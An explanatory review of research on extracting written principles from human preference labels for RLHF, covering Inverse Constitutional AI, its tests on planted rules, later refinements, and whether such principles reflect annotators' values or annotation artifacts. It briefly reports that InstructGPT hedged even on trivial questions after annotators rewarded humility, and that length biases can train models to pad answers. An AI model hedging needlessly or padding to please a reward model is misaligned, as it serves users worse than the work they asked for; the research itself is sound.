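# Do principles distilled from preference labels reflect annotators' values or annotation artifacts?

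## Preference labels and the rules drawn from them

A preference label records a person's choice between two responses that language models wrote to the same prompt. The person, called an annotator or rater, picks the better response. AI developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels to rank models and, above all, to train them. A standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards the responses that people would probably pick.

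More recently, researchers have started to work backwards from the labels, searching a large set of choices for a few written rules that the choices seem to follow, such as "choose the more concise response". Such a rule, called a distilled principle, reads like a statement of what the annotators care about, and it may be one. But annotators choose under instructions, for pay, and sometimes when tired, between two texts that someone else supplied. Any of these conditions can leave a pattern in the labels, and a rule will describe that pattern just as well as one that came from the annotators' values.

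### One label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the annotator guidelines for an NVIDIA dataset, which give a short example of a preference label. The prompt is "Discuss the benefits of renewable energy sources." Response 1 (50 words) describes solar and wind power as naturally replenished sources that can limit climate change, and adds that switching to them would improve public health by cutting the pollution from extracting and burning fossil fuels. Response 2 (43 words) lists solar, wind and hydro power, mentions lower emissions and less reliance on fossil fuels, and ends with sustainability and future generations. Response 1 is labeled "better", the middle of three grades of preference strength. The written reason is that it gives additional information about the transition to renewables and its effect on the environment.

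Most datasets record which response the annotator chose but not why. A single choice can fit many rules, such as choosing the response that mentions health, the one with more information, the longer one, or the first one. Even ten thousand labels can separate these rules only if the rules select different responses often enough. The specimen is also a teaching example, included to show annotators how to choose, so it reflects the preference of whoever wrote the guidelines.

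### From many labels to a score

Developers can train a chatbot on the labels directly, and a widely used method called direct preference optimization (DPO) does so. In RLHF they first train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, a prediction of how much people would like the response. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, made theirs from a language model by removing its last layer and having it output a score in place of words. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

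Pr(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator picks A. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picked A and 1.31 when the annotator picked B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger correction to the scores. After many thousands of labels, the scores can predict choices well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant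 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the predicted probabilities with the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers and found a very close match for reward models trained only on helpfulness labels. In the last step of RLHF, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to favor responses that score well.

The formula has no term for annotators' reasons. Suppose that annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time and that nothing else about the responses predicts their choices. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the longer response. The gap is the same whether the annotators valued thoroughness, were following an instruction, or were barely reading. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) write in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that reward models can accurately predict which response a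 judge will prefer but give no insight into why.

### Constitutions, written first or inferred afterwards

In this field, a constitution is a short list of written principles for judging or training a model. In the original use, called constitutional AI, a developer first writes the principles, and an LLM judge (a language model that chooses between responses) then applies them to produce labels without human annotators.

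*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the procedure. It starts from existing labels and searches for a list of at most n principles that lets an LLM judge reproduce as many of those labels as possible. The share of labels reproduced is the reconstruction accuracy, and random guessing on pairs of responses would score 50%.

People want such lists for several reasons. The most obvious is to explain datasets too large to read. In one dataset, participants born in a certain region ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than other participants did, for unknown reasons. Findeis and colleagues drew constitutions from that group's labels, which suggested a preference for concise answers. This is only a hypothesis about the group, because the researchers had 30 pairs to work from and held none back for testing. Another use is to catch biases before they reach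 a model. Movva and colleagues found that visitors to a popular voting site tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A developer can also read and edit a constitution, which is hard to do with a reward model's weights, although Findeis and colleagues concede that the opaque model may be better where only accuracy matters. They also wrote personal constitutions for two users, from 9 and 12 labels. Each helped the judge match its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other's, though here too the lists were tested on the labels that had produced them.

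These uses require different things of a rule. To forecast what a reward model will learn, the rule only has to predict the labels, since a model can learn from a feature that played no part in anyone's decision. To tell a group of people what they value, or to build an assistant around one person's rules, the rule has to be one that the people concerned would endorse. Findeis and colleagues state explicitly that their method cannot establish this. The principles it produces correlate with the annotations, but several different constitutions may fit equally well, and the researchers cannot tell whether the annotators used any of them.

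### From developer to dataset

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as sampled in three steps: a prompt, then a pair of responses to it, then a label on the pair. A distilled principle describes the labels, but a pattern in the labels can come from any of these steps, or from the people who designed them.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, describes how developers usually obtain labels. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators, and the two agree on detailed instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. Labels then arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer can expect to discard more of the labels from that period. The wording of the guidelines can therefore influence the labels both through the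 instructions and through each round of correction. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this led the finished model to hedge even about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

The vendor can add its own instructions and habits, which outsiders seldom see. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), the vendor Scale AI supplied about 200 annotators in the United States and had at least two people review each annotation before NVIDIA ran its own checks. Annotators whose work must pass review have good reason to learn what reviewers accept, whether or not the official guidelines mention it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this matters. Lambert counts data collection among the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used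 to collect it.

Preference labels also depend on who the raters are. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. Such a pool leans towards the developer's judgement even before the raters read the guidelines. Bai and colleagues instead recruited crowdworkers on MTurk and Upwork, spot-checked their writing rather than their choices, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. On a sample of about 320 pairs, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

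Labels can reveal only preferences between the kinds of responses annotators are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular answers, the labels can't reveal this difference. When the researchers sampled four responses to an everyday prompt in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included at least one response that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, which are the differences between responses on which labels could reveal a preference, from expressed preferences,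 which are the differences that do predict annotators' choices.

Fatigue and pay can affect how carefully annotators read. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the median annotator made 67 comparisons, each among four responses. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on MTurk, where workers produced data much faster. A tired or hurried annotator could plausibly judge responses by features that are quick to see, such as length, layout or position on the screen.

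The developer then cleans the labels before they become a dataset. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five annotators per pair and kept the three closest labels. They dropped the tenth of tasks on which even those three were far apart, and excluded the 22% of samples whose average was zero. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 because these steps removed disagreement. The final figure describes only the remaining pairs and does not measure how firmly the annotators held their views.

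### The datasets that recur

- HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset of Bai and colleagues, with roughly 160,000 comparisons. In one part crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. In the other they had orders to provoke the model and choose the more harmful one, so that their choices have to be read in reverse.
- Chatbot Arena, now LMArena or simply Arena, is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two models and vote. The votes rank the models.
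- AlpacaEval includes a set of 648 pairs, each with labels from four annotators.
- PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced, links the ratings of 1,500 people to detailed profiles of them, and concentrates on controversial and value-laden topics.
- Community Alignment is the dataset of Zhang and colleagues: 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a written reason for 44% of them.
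- HelpSteer2 is the NVIDIA dataset of the renewable-energy specimen. Its preference part holds 7,118 pairs after cleaning, with written reasons.
- MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four labels each, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it.
- PluriHarms, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), is the odd one out. In it 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, so it contains no choices between responses, but it shows in detail how people differ.

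### "Choose the longer response"

One rule that turns up often is "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Findeis and colleagues had an LLM judge apply it to pairs of responses from three datasets. Where the judge considered it relevant, the rule matched 57% of the labels in Chatbot Arena, 58% in PRISM and 52% in AlpacaEval. Few people would say they prefer overly lengthy answers, but the rule was considered relevant to 97% of the pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which suggests that the judge simply picked the longer text.

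If a set of labels yielded the rule "choose the longer response", that rule could reflect a value, or at least stand in for one, because people who ask a question often want a full answer, and the longer reply about renewable energy did contain more. Annotators clearly think about length. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a keyword count linked 31% of the written reasons to verbosity, although such a count does not show whether the annotators were praising it or complaining about it.

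The rule favouring longer answers could also come indirectly from the annotators' instructions. The HelpSteer2 guidelines rank complete answers above incomplete ones, which favours length, but they also penalise needless verbosity and tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer when all else is equal. Or annotators could be using length as a shortcut, since they can see which of two texts is longer without reading either.

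All three causes may be at work in the same dataset, perhaps even in the same annotator, and they produce the same label, but the right response to the rule depends on which cause is behind it. If people value fuller answers, a developer who trains a model to write at length is giving them what they want. If the pattern came from the guidelines, the developer has recovered its own instructions and learned little about anyone's values. If annotators were skimming, the same training will produce padding that they would have rejected had they read it.

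## How principles are extracted, and tests on data with known rules

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) has a precisely stated goal, which Findeis and colleagues write as an optimisation problem:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all constitutions c with |c| ≤ n

Here p_o are the original labels, and p_M(c) are the labels that a language model M gives to the same pairs when it follows the constitution c. The agreement between the two sets of labels is the reconstruction accuracy, and the limit n is five in most of the experiments. The definition includes M, so the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

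### From one pair to a short list

The algorithm can't search every possible list of sentences, so it approximates, starting with a set of candidate rules. A language model is given one pair of responses and the annotator's choice, and proposes a few rules of at most ten words each that might explain the choice. By default the researchers run two prompts on every pair, because they found it hard to get both favourable and unfavourable rules from one. In the first, they ask for likely rules. In the second, they tell the model that the annotator was looking for bad samples and that every rule must name a bad trait. The second prompt also affects how the rules are worded. The disparaging tone of the rule about "overly lengthy" answers that lack brevity probably comes from this instruction, not from anything an annotator thought.

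The generation step produces a large number of candidate principles, many of them near-duplicates. The algorithm converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups candidates with similar embeddings into clusters and keeps one at random from each.

To test the surviving candidates, a language model rereads each pair without its label and votes on whether each rule favors the first response, favors the second, or does not apply. The algorithm compares these votes with the annotators' choices. It discards rules with more incorrect votes than correct ones, and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and the top n become the constitution.

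An invented example shows how the count works. Suppose there are 100 labelled pairs, and one candidate is "choose the response with a concrete example". The model votes "not applicable" on 40 pairs. On the other 60, its vote matches the annotator's choice 39 times and misses 21. The candidate's accuracy is 39/60, or 65%, and its score is 39 − 21 = 18. A second candidate, "choose the response that corrects the user's mistake", applies to 12 pairs and matches 11 of them, so its accuracy is 92% but its score is 10. A third, "choose the longer response", applies to 98 pairs and matches 59. Its accuracy is 60%, the lowest of the three, but its score is 20, the highest.

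This ranking favours weak patterns that appear throughout the dataset over strong ones that rarely apply. Almost any two responses differ in length, layout or tone, but honesty may matter in only a few pairs. An annotator who cared a great deal about honesty and slightly about length could end up with a constitution that lists length first. Overlapping rules, such as the ones about examples and length, can also be credited with the same labels.

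Finally, an LLM judge labels pairs with the whole constitution in its prompt. In the standard prompt, Findeis and colleagues instruct the judge to follow the rules where they apply and to choose at random where they don't. But they say this prompt also relies on the model's own knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution.

### Recovering planted rules

To test the procedure, the researchers created data with known reasons for each label. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write pairs of short responses that differed in a chosen respect, then labelled each pair by rule. They made three datasets, each with three rules and ten pairs per rule. The "aligned" rules matched preferences that language models already have: truthful over false answers, helpful over useless ones, and polite over rude ones. The "unaligned" dataset was the same with every label reversed. The "orthogonal" rules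 covered choices on which neither people nor models should have strong preferences: cats or dogs in a funny story, a green or a blue T-shirt, and lemon or raspberry ice cream.

A further test used real responses from AlpacaEval. The researchers reversed the majority choice of the four annotators on each pair, extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. The table gives the percentage of labels that the judge reproduced, averaged over six runs. The judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo for the first three rows and GPT-4o for the last.

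| Labels | Judge with no constitution | Judge with extracted constitution | Same, but without testing and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 92 | 69 |
| Orthogonal | 38 | 87 | 52 |
| Unaligned | 0 | 84 | 31 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 27 | 66 | 41 |

The orthogonal row is the most informative because the judge has to be told three separate things, about cats, colours and ice cream, and no single hint can replace them. On the aligned data, the judge needed no help, and a constitution could only make its choices worse. On the unaligned data, a single hint to prefer bad answers might be enough. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles can bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then reverses its usual choices even on pairs that no principle covers.

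The method mostly recovered the known rules. The best constitution contained a rule for cats over dogs and a rule for lemon, but high scores required some redundant principles. With one principle, the judge reproduced 52% of the labels; with three, 75%; with five, 87%; and with ten, 90%. A single correct rule, with coin flips on the pairs it did not cover, should have scored about 67%, so the one-principle runs did not reliably find even one correct rule. The scores are generous because the researchers tested these constitutions on the same 30 pairs that had produced them. A small reward model fine-tuned on those pairs reproduced all the labels in all three datasets.

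Findeis and colleagues describe the planted colour rule as green over blue, but the best constitution and the median one both favour blue. The labels probably favoured blue too, because the best constitution reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which it could hardly have done if it had ten colour pairs backwards. If so, the extracted rule describes the data more accurately than the published description does, which counts in the method's favour.

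The weakest constitution for the orthogonal data is more troubling because it favors "a tangy treat for refreshment" and a focus on "stability and confidence in clothing choice", although no planted rule concerned tanginess or confidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo presumably mentioned these qualities when it had to argue for lemon ice cream and a blue T-shirt, so they correlated with the real rule and could partly stand in for it. The mistake is easy to see here because the planted rules are known. If annotators of a real dataset chose responses for being correct, and the correct responses also tended to sound confident, a constitution might include a principle favoring confidence, and researchers would have no list of planted rules to check it against.

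### Reversed labels and the work of the filter

The reversed AlpacaEval labels tested whether ICAI could override the judge model's own preferences on ordinary responses. It could with GPT-4o as the judge, but GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced only 39% of the reversed labels, even with constitutions written by GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with all 648 pairs, using half for extraction and half for testing. GPT-4o reproduced 61% of the labels with a constitution and 34% without one. The constitution helped, but reversing every choice GPT-4o made without one would have scored 66%. The five principles conveyed much of the instruction to reverse the judge's usual choices, but apparently little else.

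This experiment also shows that such tests are limited in what they can establish about people, because a good score on held-out labels is evidence of a regularity in the labels but not of its source. A program produced the reversed labels by swapping the annotators' choices, so they don't express anyone's preferences. ICAI nonetheless processed them exactly as it processes genuine labels and turned them into readable constitutions, with principles such as choosing the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic".

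The last column of the table gives the accuracy when Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the clustered candidates. Accuracy fell on every dataset, to about chance on the orthogonal data and below chance on both reversed datasets. A language model's first guesses at why an annotator chose a response are therefore poor explanations on average, even when the model is given the pair and the choice. Most of the fit to the data comes from testing the candidates against the labels. This is partly reassuring, because filtering against the labels can remove explanations that the model tends to produce but that don't fit the data. But the filter only measures how well an explanation predicts the labels, so a plausible proxy that predicts them as well as the true reason passes just as easily.

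The strength of the filter depends on which labels it uses. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a system that writes a separate rubric, or set of scoring criteria, for each prompt. The system keeps the rubric only if a model that applies it to the pair of responses reproduces the recorded label. ICAI's test is similar, but it checks each candidate principle against labels across the dataset, whereas a CDRRM rubric has to explain only the pair it was written for. A criterion that merely mentions a peculiarity of the chosen response could therefore pass CDRRM's filter.

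### From planted rules to real labels

An earlier attempt shows that extraction can fail even when the rules are known. Timothy Kostolansky (2024), in an MIT thesis also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*, grouped similar preference pairs and then had a language model write a principle for each group. He tried this on HH-RLHF and on a version of it that he had relabelled using his own rules. The groups looked coherent, but they reflected conversation topics rather than preferences, and he concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution. Two pairs about cooking, for example, resemble each other even if the annotator cared about accuracy in one and politeness in the other.

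ICAI avoids this by writing candidate rules before clustering, but each rule then starts as an explanation of a single pair. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that many of the resulting rules were too specific. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. Later steps only filter the candidates, so they can't repair a badly worded one, and the random draw from each cluster can discard a good rule and keep an overly specific one.

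Henneking and Beger tried two remedies. In the first, they asked the model for more general principles and kept the candidate nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In the second, which builds on the first, they went back to clustering pairs, but grouped them by the difference between the chosen and the rejected response, which should remove much of the shared topic. They measured this difference separately for content, style and sentiment, picked out groups of three pairs whose responses differ in similar ways, and asked the model for principles that fit all three pairs.

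Their known-rule test was closer to real data than the one with cats and ice cream. They took 150 conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and kept the rejected responses. GPT-4o then rewrote each one to follow one of five principles from the original constitutional AI paper, and they used the rewrite as the chosen response. They used 100 pairs for extraction and 50 for testing. They also measured performance on real HH-RLHF labels and on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by an AI model, where they kept only pairs with clearly different ratings. As a control, they gave the judge an irrelevant constitution about topics like cats and dogs.

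| Data | Original ICAI | First remedy | Second remedy | Irrelevant constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted principles | 92.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 62.5 |
| UltraFeedback, clear differences | 71.2 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 47.0 |
| HH-RLHF, real labels | 60.7 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 |

On the planted data, the gap between 92% and 94% is one test pair. The remedies helped more on UltraFeedback, where the labels come from a model. On the human labels they made no difference, and all three constitutions were only about four points better than one about unrelated topics. With 500 test pairs, chance could shift each of these figures by a couple of points.

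The drop from over 90% to about 61% is a reason not to read too much into planted-rule tests. In those tests, each pair differs mainly in what the rule concerns, and every label follows the rule. Real annotators weigh several things at once and sometimes make mistakes. Poor extraction may not be the main reason for the low score on HH-RLHF, since Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of the pairs they both judged. But whatever the cause, a constitution that scores only slightly higher than irrelevant rules is weak evidence of what the crowdworkers valued.

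Henneking and Beger also tried to compare the extracted principles with the planted ones directly, which would be a better test than checking whether they reproduce the labels. An LLM judge rated the similarity from 1 to 10. Original ICAI and the first remedy each scored 5.0, the second remedy 5.4 and the irrelevant constitution 2.2. But the planted principles scored only 5.8 when compared with themselves. The scores separate related principles from unrelated ones, but the measure seems too crude to show whether a rule has been recovered exactly.

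Both remedies still use a model to generate the annotators' supposed reasons. Prompting it for what three pairs have in common makes a narrow principle, such as one about hot sauce, less likely, and a rule that fits all three pairs is more likely to fit others. But this doesn't bring the model's explanations closer to the annotators' actual reasons, which may have differed for each pair.

### One constitution, several readings

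*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a constitution is a self-contained text that anyone could apply. It separated three tasks that ICAI performs together: proposing the principles, deciding which response each principle favours, and combining those verdicts into one choice. The third task matters when principles conflict. For example, if a constitution recommends both concise answers and detailed steps, and the shorter of two responses leaves out a step, the list doesn't specify which principle should take priority.

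The researchers ran ICAI with six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which gave 18 combinations. In each, they kept the principles fixed and changed only the method of combining them. An LLM judge that read the whole constitution reproduced 64.5% of the held-out labels on average, while a simple majority vote among the principles reproduced 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the pairs.

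These figures imply that the two methods disagreed on about 27 of every 100 pairs. The LLM judge matched the human label in roughly 15 of those and the majority vote in roughly 11. So the judge's advantage did not come from following the same decision rule with fewer errors. For more than a quarter of the pairs, the outcome depended on how the written principles were combined.

Other methods did no better. Following the most accurate applicable principle reproduced 60.1% of the labels, and a decision tree trained on the principles' votes reproduced 58.0%. The tree's difficulty is partly that it checks principles one at a time. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree that exactly computes a majority over d principles, for odd d, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, or 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree small enough to read must therefore decide each case on a few principles, whereas the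 labels apparently reflect many weak considerations together.

Clifford and colleagues point out that an LLM judge can go beyond the votes by deciding which principles matter, smoothing over vague wording and adding its own criteria. Their prompt leaves ample room for this, since it asks which response is "better overall" in light of the principles. Some of the resulting accuracy therefore comes from the judge. Earlier results on AlpacaEval suggest that this share can be large. On the original, unreversed labels, GPT-4o reproduced 73% with no constitution and 68% with an extracted one. The model could predict the annotators' choices at least as well without the principles, so a reader who saw only the 68% figure might wrongly credit the principles with explaining two-thirds of those choices.

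Models also differ in how they apply the same principle. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same sample of principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time (the abstract says 73%). When a model repeated the task, its votes matched its earlier ones 81% of the time. The gap is evidence, as Clifford and colleagues argue, that models interpret the wording differently. But most of the disagreement remains when the same model repeats the task, which suggests that many principles are too vague, or many pairs too close, for a stable verdict.

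Agreement also varied between pairs of models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 80% of their votes, about as often as a model agrees with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed on only 65% to 67%. More capable models may therefore read a constitution in more similar ways, which would make constitutions more portable, though their shared reading may still differ from an annotator's.

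Principles extracted by one company's model can guide another's, though less effectively. When Findeis and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus one of GPT-4o's constitutions for the reversed AlpacaEval labels, Claude's agreement with those labels rose from 24% to 59%. GPT-4o reached 70% with the same constitution. *PReMISE* (2026) instead scores every rubric under one fixed judge. This makes the rubrics comparable, although each score still depends on how that judge interprets the rubric.

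The extracted principles also depend on the model that proposes them. From the same PRISM data, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced constitutions that reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels. The first ten principles on DeepSeek's list include expressing understanding of the user's concern, attending to relationships and fully embodying a character's traits. Those on GPT-4o-mini's list include inviting the user to elaborate, giving more detailed cleaning steps and advising on cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of runs because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how often similar scores accompany such different lists. It does show that an organisation trying to learn what PRISM's participants care about could get a different answer depending on the model it used, and that a reader who saw only one list could badly misjudge how well the data supported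 it.

Many of the principles on such lists have very little evidence to support them. In one AlpacaEval run, the typical selected principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs. On average, the selected principles were right 88% of the time on training pairs but only 59% of the time on held-out pairs. Across all 18 combinations, the majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5% on training pairs to 60.7% on held-out pairs.

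### Principles with exceptions

Clifford and colleagues propose ICAI+, a refinement that changes how the algorithm generates candidate principles. It tests each new principle on up to 100 labelled training pairs and drops it early if it rarely applies or is right less than about 55% of the time. If the accuracy is middling, usually between 55% and 65%, the algorithm shows a model some pairs on which the principle failed and some on which it succeeded, asks for a more precise version, and adds that version to the pool. Once it has 50 principles, the algorithm picks 30 that work well together in a majority vote.

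ICAI might produce the principle "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity", whereas ICAI+ produces one that favours concrete details about features, except when the prompt asks for brevity or a simple format. On held-out pairs, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, close to that of the LLM judge, which rose from 64.5% to 65.5%. Agreement between the two rose from 73% to 78%. With better principles, the outcome depended less on the judge's unstated preferences, and a user could replace the judge with a simple count of votes and lose almost no accuracy. ICAI+ did little to reduce the differences between models. Their agreement on votes rose from 72% to 73%, while their agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 83% to 81%, mainly because the weakest model handled the longer wording poorly.

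The model added each exception to repair mismatches with the labels, so an exception can reflect an artifact even when it sounds like a person's considered view, such as valuing detail except when someone has asked for a short answer. If a tired annotator picked the shorter response on several pairs, the model could find something else those pairs shared and add it as a condition. The improvement on held-out pairs makes it unlikely that most of the rewriting merely fits such accidents. But it doesn't rule out artifacts that recur, such as a guideline telling every annotator to prefer the shorter answer when two are otherwise equal. That guideline would produce the same exception in both training and test data, and ICAI+ would be correct to find it.

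### Reasons that a model imagines

Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that asking a model once for an explanation misses much of the nuance in a complex decision. They have a model play several personas who debate each comparison and offer competing rationales. They then derive principles from these rationales and use them to guide either an LLM judge or a decision tree. On two benchmarks of preferences in creative work, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, the method predicted choices better on average than earlier principle-based methods and than prompting a model to deliberate. LLM annotators also preferred the constitutions it produced.

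Using debate is reasonable because ICAI's filter can only select from the candidates it receives. If no candidate mentions the annotator's real reason, testing won't find it. Someone who preferred one story to another may have liked its ending, its restraint or a single joke, and several personas are more likely to identify the right reason than a single explanation is. Better prediction suggests that the debates found considerations that earlier methods had missed.

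The claim that the result is a more faithful structure of preferences is harder to accept if "faithful" means faithful to the people who chose. The personas are a language model's simulation of how different readers might argue. They have no access to the annotator, so a debate among them can produce a persuasive reason for a choice that someone made carelessly. Approval from LLM annotators is even weaker evidence, since it may show only that models favor model-written commentary on literature.

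Models don't reliably explain even their own choices. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics* (2026) reports a test in which language models answered questions from an experiment on affordable housing. Asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices, as well as which considerations the models mentioned. In ICAI and its successors, the choice is already recorded, so asking for a rationale can't change it. But the format of the request can still affect which reasons come up, as it did with the prompt requiring bad traits.

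An imagined rationale can serve as a hypothesis about an annotator, but the labels can only show whether it predicts the annotator's choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) instead extends ICAI with reasons people gave in their own words.

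## What would show that a principle is a value

A constitution could reproduce every label in a dataset without showing why the annotators chose as they did, because any two rules that pick the same responses get the same reconstruction accuracy. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their results illustrate it. On AlpacaEval's original labels, three of their six runs produced constitutions with principles favouring verbose or redundant responses, and one constitution included a principle favouring concise ones.

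Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously followed the rule about verbosity. Their software displays a warning with every constitution it generates. They caution that when several principles fit a demographic group's labels, someone who wanted to disparage the group could choose the least flattering one.

### Two causes, one weight

Collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity. An invented example shows why. Suppose that annotators compare pairs in which one response is more complete than the other and the two are otherwise alike. In the Bradley-Terry formula, completeness adds some weight to the score of the fuller response. The annotators' own liking for complete answers contributes v to this weight, and a guideline telling them to prefer complete answers contributes g:

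Pr(annotator picks the fuller response) = sigmoid(v + g)

If annotators pick the fuller response 77% of the time, the weight from their own values (v) and the weight from the guideline (g) add up to 1.2 in log-odds. That sum could be 1.2 + 0, if they care about completeness and learned nothing from the guideline, or 0.2 + 1.0, if they are nearly indifferent to completeness and followed the guideline. Both cases produce the same 77%, so a larger dataset can't distinguish them, and neither can held-out pairs labelled under the same guideline.

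Labels from a second group of annotators who never see the instruction can distinguish the two cases. These annotators would pick the fuller response 77% of the time if v is 1.2 and 55% of the time if v is 0.2, so a couple of hundred labels should be enough.

This comparison works only if researchers assign people to the groups at random. If the uninstructed labels come from another vendor, the groups may differ in v as well as in g. The two influences also have to be additive, and they might not be. People who would give completeness a weight of 0.8 without instructions might, once instructed, ignore their own view and apply the rule with a weight of 1.2. Subtraction would then put the guideline's contribution at 0.4, even though the guideline determined all of the instructed choices. The 0.8 would still be a fair measure of how these people choose without instructions.

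Attention also complicates the comparison. If annotators with a weight of 1.2 answered half the pairs at random, they would pick the fuller response 63% of the time and the fitted weight would fall to 0.55, even though they cared about the same things. So a guideline that only made people read more carefully could look like one that changed their choices. Measuring several features at once helps, because inattention shrinks all the weights, while an instruction about completeness should mainly affect one. Removing the guideline also leaves other artifacts in place. If people also pick the fuller response because they are skimming and it looks more substantial, the uninstructed weight is v plus the effect of skimming, and measuring that effect requires a separate experiment.

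*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats the wider problem as one of causal inference. It sets out assumptions under which observed choices would reveal what causes a preference, and questions whether ordinary data collection meets them. One concern is that people's objectives can affect both which texts they judge and how they judge them. On a public voting site, for instance, programmers may ask for code and also like short answers. A rule favouring brevity in answers about code would then partly reflect programmers' tastes, and might not hold for a beginner who asked the same question.

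### Answers without opinions

A principle reflects a value only if it describes a consideration that the annotator would also apply on other occasions, under equivalent wordings, and under different instructions. Survey researchers have argued for decades about how often people's answers stay consistent even from one occasion to another.

Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when coin flips would have produced 10. Converse could predict the answers in the third round as well from the first round as from the second, although the second should have predicted them better if people had been gradually changing their minds. He concluded that the only plausible explanation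 was that some people held perfectly stable opinions and the rest answered at random. On that model, about 30% of people had an opinion and the other 70% matched their earlier answer half the time, which gives the observed 13 in 20.

The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. It fitted the answers to the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds. The random answers became known as non-attitudes.

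Converse argued that bad questions did not explain the inconsistent answers, because people who had raised the subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. Their answers were nearly as stable as party loyalty. Achen (1975) disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*. He modelled the vagueness of the questions and answer categories as measurement error, and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency.

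The same dispute arises over preference labels. If an annotator picks the first of two responses about renewable energy on Monday and the second on Friday, she may have no view about such answers. She may also have a view that doesn't show in her labels because the responses are too similar or the word "better" is too vague. Researchers could adapt Converse's check by testing whether people with an evident interest in energy policy label the same pair more consistently.

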